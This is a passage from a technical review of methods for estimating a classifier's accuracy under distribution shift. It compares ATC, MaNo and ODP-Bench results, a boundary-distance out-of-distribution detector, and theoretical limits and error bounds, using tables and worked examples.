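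Softmax is the usual way to compute the shares, but it exaggerates errors in large logits. Xie and colleagues therefore replace the exponential $e^q$ with the polynomial $1 + q + q^2/2$ when the network's average confidence is low. They then subtract the smallest resulting value from each value and rescale the differences to add up to 1. The table shows the effect for three classes.

| Logits | Softmax shares (%) | Polynomial shares (%) |
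|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 87, 12, 2 | 75, 25, 0 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 98, 2, 0 | 77, 23, 0 |

Doubling the logits hardly changes the polynomial shares. However, the polynomial increases as the logit falls below $-1$, so it wrongly gives a class with a logit of $-8$ more weight than one with a logit of 4.

The rule for switching between the two versions is also unclear. Xie and colleagues use the polynomial when the average of $-\ln p$ over all samples and classes is at most 5. With $K$ classes, this average is at least $\ln K$, which is 5.8 for the 345 classes of DomainNet. Yet they report that it stayed below the threshold under natural shifts, including DomainNet. Perhaps they subtracted $\ln K$ before applying the threshold.

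The experiments measured how closely the score and the true accuracy followed a straight line across many shifted test sets, for each of three residual network designs. The table gives the average $R^2$.

| Test data | Average confidence | ATC | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Entity-13, subclass shift | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
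| PACS, changes of style | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home, changes of style | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet, changes of style | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

All three methods did well on corrupted images, but only MaNo did well on all the changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches. The polynomial raised the $R^2$ of one design from 0.54 to 0.83 on PACS but made almost no difference on Office-Home.

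### Confident mistakes

Xie and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the Latin alphabet and then applied to Cyrillic. The Cyrillic letters В, Н, Р and С represent the sounds V, N, R and S, but the network classifies them as B, H, P and C. If a test set contains 100 such letters and only two have scores below the ATC threshold, the estimated accuracy is 98 per cent, while the true accuracy is zero. MaNo's score would be close to its maximum, because the network assigns almost all of the probability to one letter each time.

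As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, no normalisation of the logits can correct this, because the logits contain no sign of the mistake. They also warn against using the score after test-time adaptation, which continues to train a network on new, unlabelled data. Some forms of adaptation make the network more confident whether or not it is right.

ATC can also overestimate the error. If blur halves every margin in the ATC example without changing any prediction, three of the ten source images fall below 0.7, and the estimated error rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

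### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained networks. Most of the networks classify images, and they include vision transformers and convolutional designs. The benchmark tests how well the methods predict which of many networks will do best on given data, whereas Xie and colleagues had mostly studied predicting on which data a given network would do well.

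The score is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ networks, where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s predicted and true rank,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Like Kendall's $\tau$, Spearman's $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1, but their values are not interchangeable. If two rankings of four networks differ only in the order of the top two, $\rho$ is 0.80 and $\tau$ is 0.67.

The next table shows the published correlations, averaged over three groups of datasets. The confidence difference is the change in average confidence between source and new data. Agreement uses how much networks agree with each other on the new data.

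| Kind of shift | Datasets | ATC | MaNo | Confidence difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | 4 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Natural shifts | 22 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Subgroups with a misleading pattern | 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Every method does best on synthetic corruption, which earlier studies used most. Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods generally fail under natural shifts. That conclusion is a little too negative about ATC. They consider a method effective if its correlation is above 0.7, and ATC meets that standard on 16 of the 22 natural datasets, while MaNo meets it on two.

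ATC's results still vary too much between datasets to rely on without checking. Its correlation is 0.98 for cell images from new experimental batches, 0.30 for tissue images from other hospitals and −0.10 for video frames. On the two text datasets, the correlation is 0.75 for product reviews and 0.81 for online comments.

MaNo beat ATC in the experiments of Xie and colleagues but did much worse than ATC on ODP-Bench, probably because the networks in ODP-Bench differ in design and therefore in the typical size of their logits. ATC corrects for such differences by setting a separate threshold for each network, and MaNo has no comparable correction. ATC also uses each network's source error, which MaNo does not. On ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original ImageNet, ATC scores 0.99 and MaNo 0.15. Accuracy on the original images might rank the networks almost as well as ATC there, but the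 main results don't include that baseline.

The choice of statistic also affects how accurate a method appears. On one part of Office-Home, MaNo had an $R^2$ of 0.91 but a rank correlation of only 0.48. A few networks with very low accuracy produced most of the apparent linear relationship, and MaNo ranked the others poorly.

The three subgroup datasets resemble the Cyrillic example. In CelebA, a collection of faces, most of the blond people in the training images are women, and the test images show blond men. Networks tend to classify these men as not blond, with high confidence. On CelebA, ATC has a correlation of 0.39 and MaNo 0.46. To check whether subgroups cause trouble in general, Yu and colleagues tested each category of PACS separately. These categories have no such misleading pattern, and ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88, so the pattern is a more likely cause of the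 low correlations than subgroups in general.

### Using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs

Instead of estimating accuracy on a whole dataset, researchers can use distance to the boundary to judge whether a single input is out-of-distribution. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) does this in the last hidden layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. The distance $D_k(h)$ from the activations $h$ to the boundary between the predicted class $m$ and another class $k$ is therefore the difference between their logits divided by the length of $w_m - w_k$, as for any linear classifier. The detector averages this distance over all the other classes and divides by the distance from $h$ to the mean activations $\mu$ of the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives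 the full score for $C$ classes as

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{k \neq m} \frac{D_k(h)}{\lVert h - \mu \rVert_2}$$

The detector flags an input as out-of-distribution if its score is below a chosen threshold.

Boundary distance must be divided by distance from the training mean because activations far from the mean also tend to be far from the boundaries. Suppose a familiar image has an average boundary distance of 4 and lies 5 from the mean, while an unfamiliar one has a boundary distance of 6 and lies 15 from the mean. The unfamiliar image would look more typical by boundary distance alone. Dividing gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.6 flags only the unfamiliar image. Plots in the detector's paper support the division, since familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped in boundary distance overall but separated among inputs at similar distances from the mean.

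The score also avoids part of the problem with scaled-up inputs, whose raw margins can grow without limit. As $h$ moves away from the mean in a fixed direction, the distances in the numerator and denominator eventually grow in proportion, so the score approaches an average of cosines, which is at most 1.

However, a network may correctly classify a pencil drawing of a frog even though the drawing is clearly out-of-distribution, and it may misclassify a Cyrillic В that looks exactly like a training image. The share of inputs flagged as unfamiliar is therefore not an estimate of the error rate.

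### Why every method needs an assumption about the shift

Garg and colleagues prove that we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the source data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. If two such relationships remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, but the unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

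Suppose a classifier labels every brown mango ripe and every green one unripe. In the source data, 40 per cent of mangoes are brown, and all of those are ripe. In the new data, 64 per cent are brown. The table shows two explanations for the change.

| Data | Brown and ripe (%) | Green and ripe (%) | Green and unripe (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| New, under label shift | 64 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
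| New, under covariate shift | 64 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

A sample with 64 brown mangoes and 36 green ones per hundred could result from either kind of shift. Under label shift, ripe mangoes have become more common, but a ripe mango is as likely to be brown as before, while under covariate shift, brown mangoes have become more common, but a green mango is as likely to be ripe as before. Any method that uses only the unlabelled mangoes must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

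Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions and claim that the two errors differ for every classifier. This claim is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. The errors are equal if the source classes are equally common and the boundary lies midway between them. The impossibility result still holds, since proving it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

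An explicit assumption can at least give an upper limit on the error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compare the network $h$ with a second classifier $h'$, the critic. The disagreement discrepancy is the share of new inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \Pr_{\text{new}}[h \neq h'] - \Pr_{\text{source}}[h \neq h']$$

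If the critic were the true labelling $y^*$, each disagreement would be an error, and the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in error. The true labelling is unknown, so they train a critic to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on source data} + \Delta(h, h')$$

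For example, suppose the network has a source error of 5 per cent, and the critic disagrees with it on 4 per cent of source inputs and 30 per cent of new ones. The new error is then at most $5 + (30 - 4) = 31$ per cent, before allowing for sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg consider the assumption reasonable because the critic is chosen to make this network fail, whereas the true labels are not.

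Even this assumption fails in a version of the alphabet example. Suppose the source data contain only the Latin letters B, H, P and C, and the new data contain their Cyrillic look-alikes in the same proportions. If the images are identical, any critic that takes only the images as input disagrees with the network equally often on both sets, so its discrepancy is zero. The upper limit would then equal the source error, even though the network would misclassify every new letter. Detecting this would require labels from the new alphabet.
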